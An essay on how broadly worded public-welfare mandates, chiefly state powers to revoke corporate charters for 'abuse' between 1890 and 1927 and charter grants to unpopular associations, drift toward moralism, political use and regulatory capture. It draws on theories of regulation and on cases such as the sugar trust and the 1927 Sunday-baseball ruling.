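# How Broad Public Welfare Mandates Drift Toward Moralism, Political Use and Capture

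## What open-ended mandates are and how their use can change

To prevent crashes, a law can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, or it can forbid driving at an "unreasonable" speed. Lawyers call the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. With the 55-mile-an-hour rule, the legislature decides in advance what counts as a violation, and the police officer only has to read a radar gun. Under the "unreasonable" standard, the officer and perhaps a judge decide afterwards, based on the rain, the traffic and the driver.

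An open-ended mandate is a legal power whose wording leaves officials to decide what counts as a violation. Several of the broadest powers that American governments hold over businesses and working people are of this kind. States can dissolve a corporation for "abuse" of its powers. Federal regulators grant and renew broadcast licenses under a test of "public interest, convenience, or necessity". State boards can reject applicants to a profession who lack "good moral character", a phrase that statutes usually leave undefined. Such mandates let a government act against harms that nobody foresaw, but they also let officials use the power in ways the legislature never had in mind. Anyone who drafts an AI safety law has to weigh that benefit against that risk.

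The powers over corporations, broadcasters and professions work through charters and licenses. A charter is a state grant that creates a corporation and sets its powers. A license is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as transmitting on a radio frequency or practicing dentistry. The government can refuse or revoke either one, and losing it can end a business or a career. The holder therefore has a lot at stake in a dispute over what an adjective in the mandate means.

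### Why legislatures choose open words

The usual economic account comes from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares the costs of the two forms. A rule usually costs more to write, because somebody has to study the roads and decide whether the speed limit should be 55 or 45. A standard usually costs more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think reasonable or pay a lawyer for advice, and the court has to decide the question in each case.

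Whether a detailed rule is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on how often the law will apply. Suppose writing the rule costs $1 million more than passing the standard, and the rule then saves drivers, police and courts a total of $100 each time it applies. The savings cover the extra cost after 10,000 applications, and a busy state soon issues that many speeding tickets. If prosecutors invoke a law against corporate misconduct only a dozen times in fifty years, the savings never cover the cost of a detailed rule, and on cost alone the legislature does better to write "abuse" and leave the details to a judge.

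Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so a rule may change behavior where a standard leaves them guessing. He treated the choice between rules and standards as separate from the choice between simple and complex laws. A speed limit that varied with weather, road and vehicle would still be a rule, though its drafters would have to do more work in advance. The common criticism that rules are crude therefore applies only to simple ones, such as a flat limit of 55 that is too high in fog and too low on an empty desert road.

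In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislators who can state the outcome they want do best to write it into the statute. Legislators cannot state one when the right policy depends on technical information or on knowledge that keeps changing. The paper's example was air pollution in the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had a firm understanding of how emissions affected air quality or what it would cost to cut them.

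Legislators also have political reasons to delegate in vague terms. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1981), Fiorina listed several reasons for delegation besides uncertainty, including a belief that administrators do the job better and a wish to avoid the political consequences of regulating directly. Two factions that disagree about what the public interest requires can both vote for the phrase "public interest", each hoping that the agency will read it their way. Legislators can then blame the agency if it does something unpopular. Fiorina called these ideas exploratory and drew no firm conclusions. They do suggest that vague wording is weak evidence of what a legislature wanted, since legislators may choose the same words because they are uncertain, need a compromise or want to avoid blame.

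### Drift, and how to tell it from adaptation

Drift is a lasting change in what officials use a mandate for, away from the purposes lawmakers gave when they adopted it, while the text stays the same. A single bad decision is not drift, and neither is a change the legislature makes by amending the law.

The ban on unreasonable driving can drift toward moralism, political use or capture. Moralism is punishing conduct that officials think immoral without showing any harm that the law exists to prevent. An example would be police using the ban against unmarried couples who sit in parked cars and endanger nobody. Political use is rewarding or punishing people for their views or for their relations with those in power, and it would include stopping cars with the opposition party's stickers. Capture is the use of a mandate to benefit the firms or trade it is supposed to regulate. It would occur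 if the local taxi company persuaded the police to force its new competitors out of business with tickets.

A new use of a mandate is not by itself evidence of drift, however. Police who apply a 1920s ban on unreasonable driving to a driver typing on a phone are using the law for its original purpose, even though no legislator of the 1920s imagined that case. Some political scientists use "drift" for a different problem, which this kind of flexibility solves. In the work of Callander and Krehbiel, drift means that the effects of a fixed law change because the world around it changes, and giving an agency discretion is one way to keep policy in step.

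Four questions help to distinguish drift from proper adaptation. The first is whether the new use serves the purpose that lawmakers stated in the text, the committee reports or the debates. The second is whether officials showed that the conduct caused, or was likely to cause, the kind of damage the law exists to prevent. The third is whether officials treated the target the same way as others who did the same thing. The fourth is whether the decision benefited the public the law was supposed to protect or a competitor, a political party or an official.

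Comparison with similar offenders is often the most useful test, because a selective prosecution can pass the test of harm. Every driver stopped with the wrong sticker may really have been driving badly, so the evidence of bias is that the police let equally bad drivers go. Gain is the easiest sign to find and to misread, since nearly any act of regulation leaves somebody better off.

The test is hard to apply when the stated purpose is itself "the public interest", because that gives little to measure against. The assessment then has to rely on what the sponsors complained of at the time and how officials used the power in its first years. If the legislature set out to police morals from the beginning, officials who punish immorality are carrying out the law, and the objection is to the law itself.

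### Why the use of a mandate changes

The oldest of the well-known explanations is the life cycle that Bernstein (1955) described in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, in which an agency passes through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger at some abuse builds until the legislature creates a commission. The young commission is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces an industry with good lawyers. Then the public's attention moves elsewhere. The commissioners still meet the industry every day and have few other allies, so they settle into routine and precedent. In its old age, the commission mostly protects the industry's position.

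Weingast (1978) tested this account in a doctoral thesis against two rivals, using congressional appropriations to agencies. In Weingast's own model, an agency serves a broad group of voters while they reward politicians on the issue, and producers take over once the rewards stop. Unlike in Bernstein's cycle, a captured agency can return to serving voters if they start to care again. The results were tentative, but they went against the life cycle and suggested that an agency's age matters less than whether people outside the industry still follow what it does.

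The economist George Stigler doubted that regulatory agencies start out serving the public. In a 1971 article, he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can use its power to compel to keep newcomers out of a market, hold up prices or pay subsidies. Suppose a restriction costs a million households $5 a year each and passes the money to 50 firms. No household will hire a lobbyist over $5, but each firm stands to gain $100,000 and will spend part of it on politics. Politicians need votes and money, so they supply what the organized side asks for. Occupational licensing was among Stigler's main examples.

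Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea. The distinction matters because if an industry designed the law for itself, the law did not drift from its public purpose, which was a cover from the start. Later writers have doubted that industry wins as regularly as Stigler supposed. *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), reassessed the theory in a set of essays. In one of them, the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that interest groups still thrive but that industry often comes second.

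*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains the role of morals in regulation, about which Bernstein and Stigler said little. Bruce Yandle was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, and had noticed that businesses often want the protection of regulation. Some airline executives, for instance, missed the uniform prices that regulators used to impose. The title refers to laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition one day a week. The bootleggers could profit from the laws without ever meeting the Baptists, whose moral support gave politicians a reason they could state in public.

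The same event can therefore be both moralism and capture. Campaigners can be sincere even when someone else silently benefits from their campaign. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called the idea "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair, since it describes who supports a law more than what officials later do with it.

Political scientists have studied that later stage, particularly why legislators fail to correct an agency that strays. McCubbins and colleagues modeled the problem. In a simplified version, policies lie on a single scale. Congress wants 2, the president wants 8, and they compromise on 5. The agency carries out 6 instead. Congress would like to restore 5, but the president prefers 6 and vetoes the bill. As long as the agency stays between 2 and 8, one side or the other will always block a bill to restore 5.

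Now suppose the agency goes all the way to 10. Both sides want a correction, but they do not return to 5, because the president will not accept anything worse than 10, which rules out anything below 6. The new bargain therefore lands between 6 and 8. By changing the starting point, the agency has permanently broken the original deal, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Everyone can see what happened, but in a single round of play even perfect monitoring would not help.

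This is bureaucratic drift. Courts can cause the same thing, as McCubbins and colleagues argued, because vague mandates and loose standards of judicial review leave judges room to make policy. In their example, the Clean Air Act of 1970, courts read into the law a duty to prevent "significant deterioration" of air that was already clean, and Congress could not afterwards restore its original bargain. McCubbins and colleagues measured drift against the deal among the politicians who passed the law, not against the law's public purpose, so they would not have objected to a change that suited all the interests in that deal.

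Agencies can also drift because they obey politicians. In a 1989 commentary, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to coalitional drift, in which the coalition that passed the law loses power and its successors push the agency toward their own goals. Political scientists still use both concepts; *A Race for the Regs*, a study of how federal agencies write regulations, uses them to explain why delegation is risky for lawmakers. Reducing one risk increases the other. An agency that answers closely to elected politicians is less likely to pursue its own goals, but it will change direction when the politicians change. Insulating it from them makes that change less likely but gives the agency more freedom to pursue its own goals.

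These accounts lead to different expectations, which the history of charters and licenses can check.

| Explanation | When the use of the mandate changes | Who gains | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernstein's life cycle | Slowly, as public attention fades | The regulated industry | An old agency that turns strict again |
| Stigler's theory | Hardly at all, since the industry shaped the law from the start | A small, well-organized industry | A law that the industry fought and that kept costing it money |
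| Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists | When a moral cause and a private interest want the same thing | The private interest, in money, and the campaigners, in principle | A moral campaign that succeeds though nobody profits |
| Bureaucratic drift | When officials want something else and one politician with a veto likes it | The officials and that politician | Politicians who restore the original policy |
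| Coalitional drift | After elections and new appointments | The new majority and its supporters | Enforcement that stays the same when power changes hands |

More than one of them may hold in a given case. The columns on timing and gains matter most because dates and beneficiaries are better documented than motives.

### Proving capture

Of the three forms of drift, people allege capture most freely. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, called it a "much-abused" idea. The evidence has long been thin. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter quote the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who remarked in 1974 that empirical research on the subject "has not been systematic".

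*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) makes the fullest attempt to set a standard of proof for capture. It defines capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things: an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing a motive or a benefit is not enough, because an industry can benefit from a regulation by coincidence, through official error, or because the rule serves everyone.

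This directly contradicts Stigler, who held that one should deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They take an example from the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that the firms now valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Perhaps they did, but inertia, the many veto points in American lawmaking or public support for the limit would also explain why they stopped asking.

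Even the most famous document in the field, an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, fails the test. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public while its supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railroads as it got older. Bernstein and others built on the letter. But as Carpenter and Moss observe, it records what one interested man expected and is not direct evidence of what the commission went on to do.

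Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, is the best American candidate for proven capture, but even there they find deliberate industry action hard to prove. At a Senate hearing in 1975, Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, blamed "the discretion the agency has and the use of it" and said that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favor of the firms they regulated.

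A standard that the best case barely meets may be too strict. Firms seldom write down that they intend to influence a regulator for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are now far more common. For the historical cases, it seems reasonable to treat capture as possible even without proof of intent, and to begin the inquiry with the record of who gained.

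Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. It is weak when the industry's influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Only strong capture is an argument for abolition. Capture can also reduce regulation. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get officials to loosen a rule or stop enforcing it. Open-ended mandates make this easy because they let officials decide what counts as a violation, including that nothing does.

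## Business charters revoked for abuse of powers, 1890 to 1927

The power to take back a corporation's charter is older than the United States. English kings used a writ called quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority", to make people who claimed a privilege from the Crown justify it in court. Edward I used the writ in the thirteenth century to clear away local privileges. Charles II used it for political ends. In 1683, while he was trying to force new charters on English towns, royal judges took away the City of London's corporate status. *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright* (Hall, 2026) recounts how American states inherited the procedure. By the 1890s they were using it against businesses.

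Early American legislatures granted each corporate charter by a separate statute, which set out what the company could do, how much capital it could hold and how it had to govern itself. By 1800 the states had created only about 300 corporations. In 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Dartmouth College, that a charter was a contract, which a state could not simply rescind. States responded by writing broadly worded powers to amend or revoke into new charters, statutes and constitutions. New York's code let the state sue to dissolve a corporation for "the abuse of its powers". Ohio's current code covers any corporation that has "misused a franchise, privilege, or right", where a franchise is a right granted by the state.

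### How forfeiture worked

A case began when the attorney general asked a court to make a corporation show its authority for its actions. Private citizens generally could not start one. In the Ohio case *State ex rel. Mick v. Burke*, Jones (1929) wrote that an individual could not use quo warranto to nullify a corporation's franchises. Wisconsin is one of the few states that let a private person sue if the attorney general refuses. In most states, then, one official, often elected, decided which companies had to defend their charters.

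The Missouri Supreme Court, in *State ex inf. Hadley v. Delmar Jockey Club* (1906), listed three grounds for forfeiting a charter: wilful failure to use its powers, wilful misuse of them, and use of powers the state had never granted. A failure or misuse had to concern something central to the bargain between the state and the company. Instead of revoking the charter, judges could take away only one power, suspend the judgment and add a fine, or impose only a fine.

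A dissolved company's property normally went to its creditors and stockholders rather than the state. When Ohio dissolved a margarine company in 1900, the court appointed two trustees to wind up the business for them. Missouri's attorney general asked for all the property of a racetrack company but got none of it, and the judges voted four to three against even a $5,000 fine. Owners lost the right to do business as a corporation and any value the company had as a going concern, but they kept a claim to whatever remained after it paid its debts.

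### The sugar trust

In 1887 a group of sugar refining companies in New York and other cities formed a trust. The shareholders of each company handed their shares to a board of eleven men and received trust certificates in return. The board voted the shares, chose each company's directors and collected its earnings. On the board's orders, the North River Sugar Refining Company stopped refining, which reduced the supply of sugar. New York sued to dissolve the company.

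The state won *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* in its highest court in 1890. Judge Finch called the penalty "corporate death" and held that the state had to prove both that the corporation had exceeded or abused its powers and that this had harmed or threatened the public. The offense had to be "material and serious". If a company exceeded its powers but hurt only private parties, they could sue for themselves and the state should not intervene.

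The company argued that it had done nothing because its stockholders had merely sold their shares. Finch concluded that the corporation had acted, since every officer and stockholder had acted together. He found the sale strange because the sellers had created their own buyer and set the price without consulting it. The stockholders had voted unanimously in April 1887 to join the combination, and the company's secretary signed the agreement in September. In November the stockholders passed a resolution saying that they had never agreed. Three weeks later, they resolved to sell all their stock for $325,000 to John Searles, the treasurer of another refinery in the trust. The board then took the stock from Searles in exchange for certificates with a face value of $700,000, a little more than double the sale price.

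The court decided the case on a narrow ground. The company had given up its independence and joined what amounted to a partnership of twenty corporations, and New York law did not allow corporations to form partnerships. Finch therefore thought it "needless to advance into the wider discussion over monopolies" and expressly left the subject undecided. This restraint kept the court from using the word "abuse" to write a competition policy for the state, but it also meant the court ruled only against the combination's legal form and did not address its market power. Finch pointed out that a New York statute already let manufacturing companies merge into a single corporation, as long as the new stock did not exceed the fair value of the old companies.

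In 1889, New Jersey began to let corporations own shares in other corporations, so one company could lawfully do what the board of eleven had done. Many of the dissolved sugar companies reincorporated there.

Finch's treatment of public harm mattered for later cases. He did not require evidence about prices, though cutting the supply of sugar probably did hurt buyers, and the opinion mentions the closed refinery and the trust's inflated stock. He reasoned that the state grants every charter for the public's benefit, so conduct that destroys a corporation's normal working must damage the public interest. On that reasoning, a serious enough violation of the charter nearly proves public harm by itself, so requiring such harm as the second half of the test adds little protection.

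### Margarine and a racetrack

The harm was easier to recognize in Ohio's case against the Capital City Dairy Company, which was chartered in 1893 to make oleomargarine. Oleomargarine is naturally almost white. Ohio let people make and sell it, but state laws banned coloring it like butter and required them to label it with its true name and ingredients and to provide samples for testing. The attorney general sued in 1898, alleging that the company was making 10,000 to 20,000 pounds of colored margarine a day, selling it without proper labels and refusing to provide samples.

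The company answered that it had used a harmless dye for only two months, in margarine meant for other states, and that the trouble over samples came from one personal quarrel. It offered no evidence for these claims at trial. It also argued that the state should have prosecuted it criminally and collected the fines. Spear (1900), in *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Capital City Dairy Co*, replied that a small fine would not deter a rich company when margarine cost so much less to make than butter, and that the state's food commissioner had struggled to get convictions. The violations had been "persistent, defiant and flagrant", and the court dissolved the company.

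Deceiving people about what they eat is the sort of public injury that Finch's test required. But the same laws also benefited dairies by letting them add harmless coloring to their butter, and the company complained to the US Supreme Court that this was unequal treatment. Justice White, who wrote the opinion upholding the judgment, accepted Ohio's explanation that the difference in color helped buyers tell the two products apart. That explanation is plausible, but the butter trade must have welcomed the rule too, so the case partly fits Yandle's pairing of a public cause with a private interest. The labeling and sampling rules, which the court found the company had also broken, are harder to explain as favors to dairies.

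In Missouri the harm was much less clear. The Delmar Jockey Club received a charter in 1901 to promote agriculture, hold fairs and run a racetrack in St. Louis, with bookmaking at the track. The state licensed the bookmaking and put the license fees into a fund for its annual fair at Sedalia. The legislature made bookmaking a felony from June 16, 1905. Attorney General Herbert Hadley sued six weeks later, charging that the club had kept taking bets after that date, that it had earlier taken bets from minors, and that it had never held an agricultural fair.

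In a preliminary opinion, Judge Burgess rejected the club's argument that a company could not lose its charter for criminal acts. He also held that Missouri could not call the earlier licensed betting illegal after spending the revenue from it. The final judgment, however, rested on the club's failure to hold a fair. The club had argued that its license fees helped pay for the fair at Sedalia, and the court took this as an admission that it had held none of its own. Judge Graves wrote in the final opinion that the club had been keen on gambling and "extremely indifferent" to the things "moral in character" that it had promised to do.

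The court decided the case on the written pleadings, so nobody had to prove that the lack of a fair had hurt any farmer. Burgess inferred the injury because companies all over Missouri held such fairs, which seemed to show that the public cared about them. The club had broken a real promise in its charter, and taking bets from minors could well have done some damage. But the suit came six weeks after the gambling ban and ended with the club dissolved over an agricultural exhibition, so it looks like a campaign against gambling that succeeded on a convenient ground.

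Other suits dealt with plainer wrongs. Washington State dissolved the American University of Sanipractic, a Seattle school, for fraudulently issuing diplomas to unqualified students. Ohio revoked a savings company's charter in 1901 for issuing illegal endowment certificates, and its court said the company's intent did not matter if the result was a public abuse. Cray and Drutman's 2005 survey, which Hall cites, found that states had also revoked charters for real estate fraud, for serving polluted water and for failing to lay railroad track by a promised date. One company lost its charter for keeping a president who had been convicted four times in a year of selling liquor illegally.

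### One Sunday game

On Sunday, August 22, 1926, the Philadelphia Athletics beat the Chicago White Sox 3 to 2 at Shibe Park before more than 12,000 people. A Pennsylvania law of 1794 prohibited "any worldly employment or business whatsoever" on Sundays, except works of necessity and charity, and set a fine of four dollars. *Sunday Baseball Comes to Shibe Park* (Cohen, 2022) recounts that Connie Mack, the team's manager, had gone to court three days before the game to stop the police from interfering. The club's lawyer argued that the most the police could do was arrest the players the next day and fine them four dollars. The judge granted the injunction and remarked that baseball drew people outdoors who might otherwise spend their time worse.

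The $4 fine for each offense was no deterrent, since the club's president testified that a Sunday game could bring in an extra $20,000. The mayor and the city's lawyer opposed Sunday baseball, and the head of the Philadelphia Sabbath Association called it an outrage. The state attorney general then brought a quo warranto action against the corporation that owned the team, demanding to know by what authority it played on Sundays. A county court ruled against the club in October, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the ruling by five votes to two in June 1927.

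The majority in *Commonwealth v. Amer. Baseball Club of Phila* (1927) first considered whether the game broke the law of 1794. It defined "worldly" as concerned with the enjoyments of this life, or not religious. It reasoned that Christianity was part of the common law of Pennsylvania, that the state's people were Christian and that Sunday was their holy day. Since nobody would claim that professional baseball was holy, the majority concluded that it was worldly. The club pointed out that the game had been quiet and had disturbed neither the neighbors nor anyone's worship. The majority answered that a violation did not require noise or a breach of the peace. It also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, reasoning that the words had been on the books for 133 years and that people who wanted to observe Sunday had no trouble understanding them.

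The club mainly argued that the state had chosen the wrong remedy. Its charter gave it the power to play baseball, and the legislature had set the penalty for playing on Sunday at four dollars. The majority replied that a charter could not authorize anything unlawful, and that if a court could take away all of a corporation's powers for misuse, it could take away some of them. The judgment therefore left the corporation in existence and removed only any right to stage professional baseball on its grounds on Sundays, which a permanent injunction now prohibited. The club also objected that the game had not injured the public. The majority would not say that a wilful violation of a criminal law did no public injury, and it thought the point hardly mattered because the corporation had not been dissolved.

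Finch's test had by now lost most of its force. New York's highest court had required material and serious misconduct that harmed or threatened the public. Pennsylvania's accepted one orderly ball game and presumed the harm because the game was illegal. The majority quoted a sentence from the Delmar Jockey Club case to show that a state could use quo warranto against conduct that was also a crime. But Missouri had dissolved the racetrack company for neglecting the main purpose of its charter, while the Athletics were fulfilling theirs.

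Both dissenting judges objected to the remedy. The chief justice agreed that Sunday baseball was illegal but thought that the fine in the 1794 law was the only penalty the courts could impose. He quoted the court's statement in an earlier case about stopping Sunday games that if the penalty was too small, "it is for the legislature to provide another". He added that a corporation was not "at the uncontrolled mercy of its creator".

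The longer dissent covered more of the facts. All sides agreed that the game had been orderly, and it had harmed no one. The dissenter wrongly believed that no state had ever used the writ to enforce a criminal statute; Ohio had done so against the margarine company. He was more persuasive in warning that, if one Sunday game was enough, the attorney general ought to proceed against every railroad, taxi company and newspaper that did business on Sundays. The attorney general could also proceed against factories with unguarded machinery, hotels without fire escapes and firms that overworked their employees. Every corporation would risk its charter whenever an employee broke a law, and the state would in practice choose which ones to pursue.

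The state was already enforcing the ban selectively. Cohen notes that minor-league teams played on Sundays in various parts of Pennsylvania while the courts kept the ban on the major leagues. The suit is therefore weak on both the comparison with similar offenders and the showing of harm, and it is a fairly clear case of moralism. But the legislators of 1794 did mean to protect the Sabbath, so fining the players four dollars each would have been ordinary enforcement. The drift was in using charter forfeiture, a remedy for serious injuries to the public, to punish a breach of Sunday observance. The case also counts somewhat against Yandle's theory, because Cohen's account of the opposition names clergymen and city officials but no business that stood to profit from the ban.

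The result stood until the statute was changed. A bill to allow Sunday baseball failed in 1931, although supporters brought a sick legislator to the vote by ambulance. Attendance at Athletics games fell from 839,176 in 1929 to 297,138 in 1933, and Mack blamed the lost Sundays for the sale of three players to Chicago for $100,000. Another bill passed in April 1933, after senators rejected it once and then added a referendum. Philadelphia and Pittsburgh voted yes that November, and the Athletics played their first legal regular-season Sunday home game on April 22, 1934, before 20,306 people.

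### Why the suits became rare

By then states were making little use of quo warranto against businesses, partly because charters had come to specify so little. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman 2021) traces the change from charters that legislatures granted individually to general incorporation laws, under which anyone who met standard terms could form a company. Reformers wanted the change because politicians had been handing out valuable charters to their friends. In time the states also let founders state their purpose as "any lawful business". A company with such a charter could hardly exceed its purposes or neglect them. Missouri could not have dissolved the Delmar Jockey Club for failing to hold a fair if its charter had never mentioned one. Breaking the law remained a possible ground, so the margarine and baseball suits would have been less affected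 by the change than the racetrack suit.

Competition between the states further weakened the threat of revocation, because owners who lost a charter in one state could get a new one in another. New Jersey had begun loosening its rules for directors in 1875, and after it let companies own one another's shares, other states cut their own restrictions to attract incorporation fees. Delaware benefited most and is now the legal home of more than 66 percent of the Fortune 500. A state can still expel an out-of-state company from business within its borders, as Missouri did with Standard Oil of Indiana in a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1912, but it then loses the company's jobs and trade.

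Federal law took over much of the remaining work of policing corporations. The Supreme Court at first tried to let each state regulate corporations within its borders and Congress regulate interstate commerce, and it struck down state actions that reached too far across state lines. During the 1930s and 1940s, it accepted much wider federal authority. Federal agencies could order a company to change a particular practice or pay a large sum, which suited most offenses better than dissolution.

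Governments could still revoke charters after 1927. In 1942 the US Supreme Court upheld Puerto Rico's dissolution of a company that held 12,188 acres, when the law limited agricultural corporations to 500. Ohio revoked a charter in 1988 because someone had forged two of the three signatures on the incorporation papers. As of 1995, the laws of 49 states and the District of Columbia still provided for revoking charters, so an attorney general who wanted to revoke one today would mostly need a reason and a willing court.

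### Whether to revive the power

Benjamin Seymour's *Corporate Purpose and the Separation of Powers* (2021) treats the decline as an achievement. Seymour argues that modern corporate law ended "longstanding abuses" of state executives' power to sue and created a useful balance among the branches of government. Delaware, Seymour's model, barred special charters and required legislative supermajorities to change its corporate law. It let founders define their company's powers, which left the executive less to police, and gave independent courts much of the authority over corporate law. Under the older system, Seymour adds, dissolutions closed factories, put employees out of work and frightened investors, and the threat of opportunistic suits lowered the market value of the country's largest companies.

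Seymour also found that officials abused their power by not bringing suits. Governors and attorneys general in the early republic often declined to enforce the limits in charters, sometimes because they feared powerful investors. A single official with broad power can therefore protect well-connected companies by not suing them, as well as threaten unpopular ones.

Hall, a law student at Lewis & Clark, wants the states to use quo warranto again. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Hall expects this to weaken federal regulators and thinks that states could fill part of the gap. Hall also argues that large companies treat fines as a cost of business. General Motors sold cars with a defective ignition switch that killed at least 124 people, and the Department of Transportation fined it a record $35 million,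 although the company paid far more in other penalties and settlements. Hall thinks Seymour's balance is good only for corporations.

Hall responds to the fear of abuse by saying that a search of Oregon's records turned up only one suit to revoke a charter for corporate wrongdoing, an optometry case in which the court declined to dissolve the company. This is weak evidence, because a power that officials almost never use will produce few abuses, and Hall is asking them to use it much more. Hall also presents the baseball case as a model for dealing with widespread harms, because the court acted although no particular person had suffered. That approach would help against a polluter that does a little damage to everyone, but it also let Pennsylvania punish a game that everyone admitted had disturbed no one.

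Hall's argument about fines is stronger. A four-dollar fine would never have stopped the Athletics, and small fines had not stopped the margarine company. But Pennsylvania's chief justice answered in 1927 that the legislature can raise the penalty for the conduct it wants to stop, and that everyone who breaks the law then faces the same penalty. That answer still seems right for most such cases. Forfeiture is easier to defend for companies whose whole business is a fraud, such as the Seattle diploma school, because no fine would leave a business worth keeping. Oregon's short record also leaves out what happened when other states used their charter powers against unpopular associations, which had more to fear from a hostile attorney general than a baseball team did.

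## Charter powers used against unpopular associations

Charles II wanted the City of London's charter so that he could control its juries. London's voters had been choosing sheriffs from the Whigs, the party that opposed the court, and the sheriffs picked the jurors. In 1681 a London grand jury refused to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury, the leader of the opposition, for treason. The king's lawyers then brought a quo warranto action that did not mention juries but charged that the City had collected unlawful tolls at its markets and had printed a petition criticizing the king for suspending Parliament. In June 1683 the judges declared the City's liberties forfeit, and the king took over the choice of its officers. Parliament annulled the judgment in 1690, after the revolution that drove out Charles's brother, James II.

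The suit had some basis, since the City had set the market tolls and printed the petition. But the king probably would not have sued if London's juries had been convicting his enemies. After independence, American legislatures took over the Crown's power to grant charters, and they too could use it to help friends and hurt enemies.

### Who could get a charter

Bloch and Lamoreaux (2015), in *Voluntary Associations, Corporate Rights, and the State*, studied how officials used charter powers on American nonprofit groups between 1750 and 1900. They searched databases of state session laws, went through several states' published lists of corporations, and read court decisions on charters and bequests, hundreds of documents in all. They concluded that Americans were free to form almost any association, but that legislators and judges gave corporate rights mainly to groups they considered harmless.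 A group with these rights could own property, go to court in its own name and receive bequests with little risk of a challenge, and its members were usually not liable for its debts.

Craftsmen's societies had particular trouble getting charters, because legislators suspected them of planning to raise wages. In 1816 the New York Typographical Society, a printers' group, asked for a charter that listed better working conditions among its aims. The legislature refused, then passed the bill two years later, after the society had dropped that aim. Six New York charters from 1807 to 1818 forbade labor groups to make rules about wages or their members' business.

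Most of the labor charters also had a confiscation clause. If the society pursued purposes other than those "intended and contemplated by this act", it would cease to exist and the state would take all its property. States did not normally take a business's property when they dissolved it. Bloch and Lamoreaux counted how often the clause appeared in different kinds of New York charters.

| Type of group | Period | Charters with the confiscation clause |
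| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor mutual-aid societies | 1790–1819 | 11 of 13 |
| European immigrants' mutual-aid societies | Before 1820 | 7 of 9 |
| Free Black mutual-aid societies | Before 1820 | 2 of 2 |
| Other fraternal groups | 1780–1848 | 60 percent |
| Other charities | 1780–1848 | 60 percent |
| Religious and educational societies | 1780–1848 | None |

The gap between labor societies and charities is only about three charters, because at the charities' rate about eight of the thirteen labor charters would have had the clause. The comparison sample of 71 charters may also understate how often ordinary charities faced the clause before 1820, since it runs to 1848, by which time legislators had relaxed many such terms. The contrasts with churches and schools and with business corporations are much harder to explain away. Business charters almost never had the clause unless the company ran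 something like a turnpike on public land.

The wage bans are better evidence of motive, since their wording shows what legislators feared. Bloch and Lamoreaux describe no case in which New York seized a society's property. The threat may have been enough, since a society could lose its fund for members' widows depending on a judge's view of what an act had "contemplated".

The Tammany Society, the club at the center of New York City's Democratic machine, got far better terms. Few other groups so openly partisan got a charter, but the legislature granted Tammany one in 1805, shortly after the society's political allies won both houses. The charter had no expiry date and let Tammany write its own rules on elections and membership. In 1809 a former member complained that this supposed charity had become "perverted to the worst purposes of faction", the kind of departure that the confiscation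 clause punished in other groups. His challenge failed, as did later ones in the 1850s and 1870s, and in 1867 the legislature raised the limit on how much property Tammany could own.

Legislatures occasionally revoked or revised existing charters, as Vermont, Massachusetts and Rhode Island did to Masonic lodges in the 1830s, at the height of a popular movement against the Freemasons. All three states had restored the charters by the 1860s. More often, legislatures refused to grant charters in the first place. New Hampshire chartered the churches of the Free Will Baptists without difficulty but turned down the denomination's printing house every year from 1833 until 1846, because most legislators regarded its newspaper as "a vehicle of abolitionism".

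The general incorporation laws that spread from the mid-1800s usually covered a nonprofit group only if it fitted a category such as "charitable" or "benevolent". In New York and Pennsylvania, each application needed a judge's approval. A Pennsylvania court rejected a social club in 1891 because its directors were all Chinese and might not keep to its stated purposes. A New York court turned down a Jewish organization in 1896 because it planned to meet on Sundays, although other corporations in the city already did so. Pennsylvania's judges also refused political clubs, and in 1900 a New York court held that parties had become parts of the state rather than private associations. Among groups that campaigned for social change, only temperance societies got charters with any frequency.

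Labor unions eventually won the right to incorporate but mostly declined to use it. Congress passed an incorporation law for national unions in 1886, and several states passed their own. But by then judges were issuing orders against strikes and boycotts, and a corporation was easier to sue than a loose body of workers. When the lawyer Louis Brandeis urged the union leader Samuel Gompers to have unions incorporate, Gompers answered, "No, thank you!" because he could see that a charter would also give hostile courts a way to act against them.

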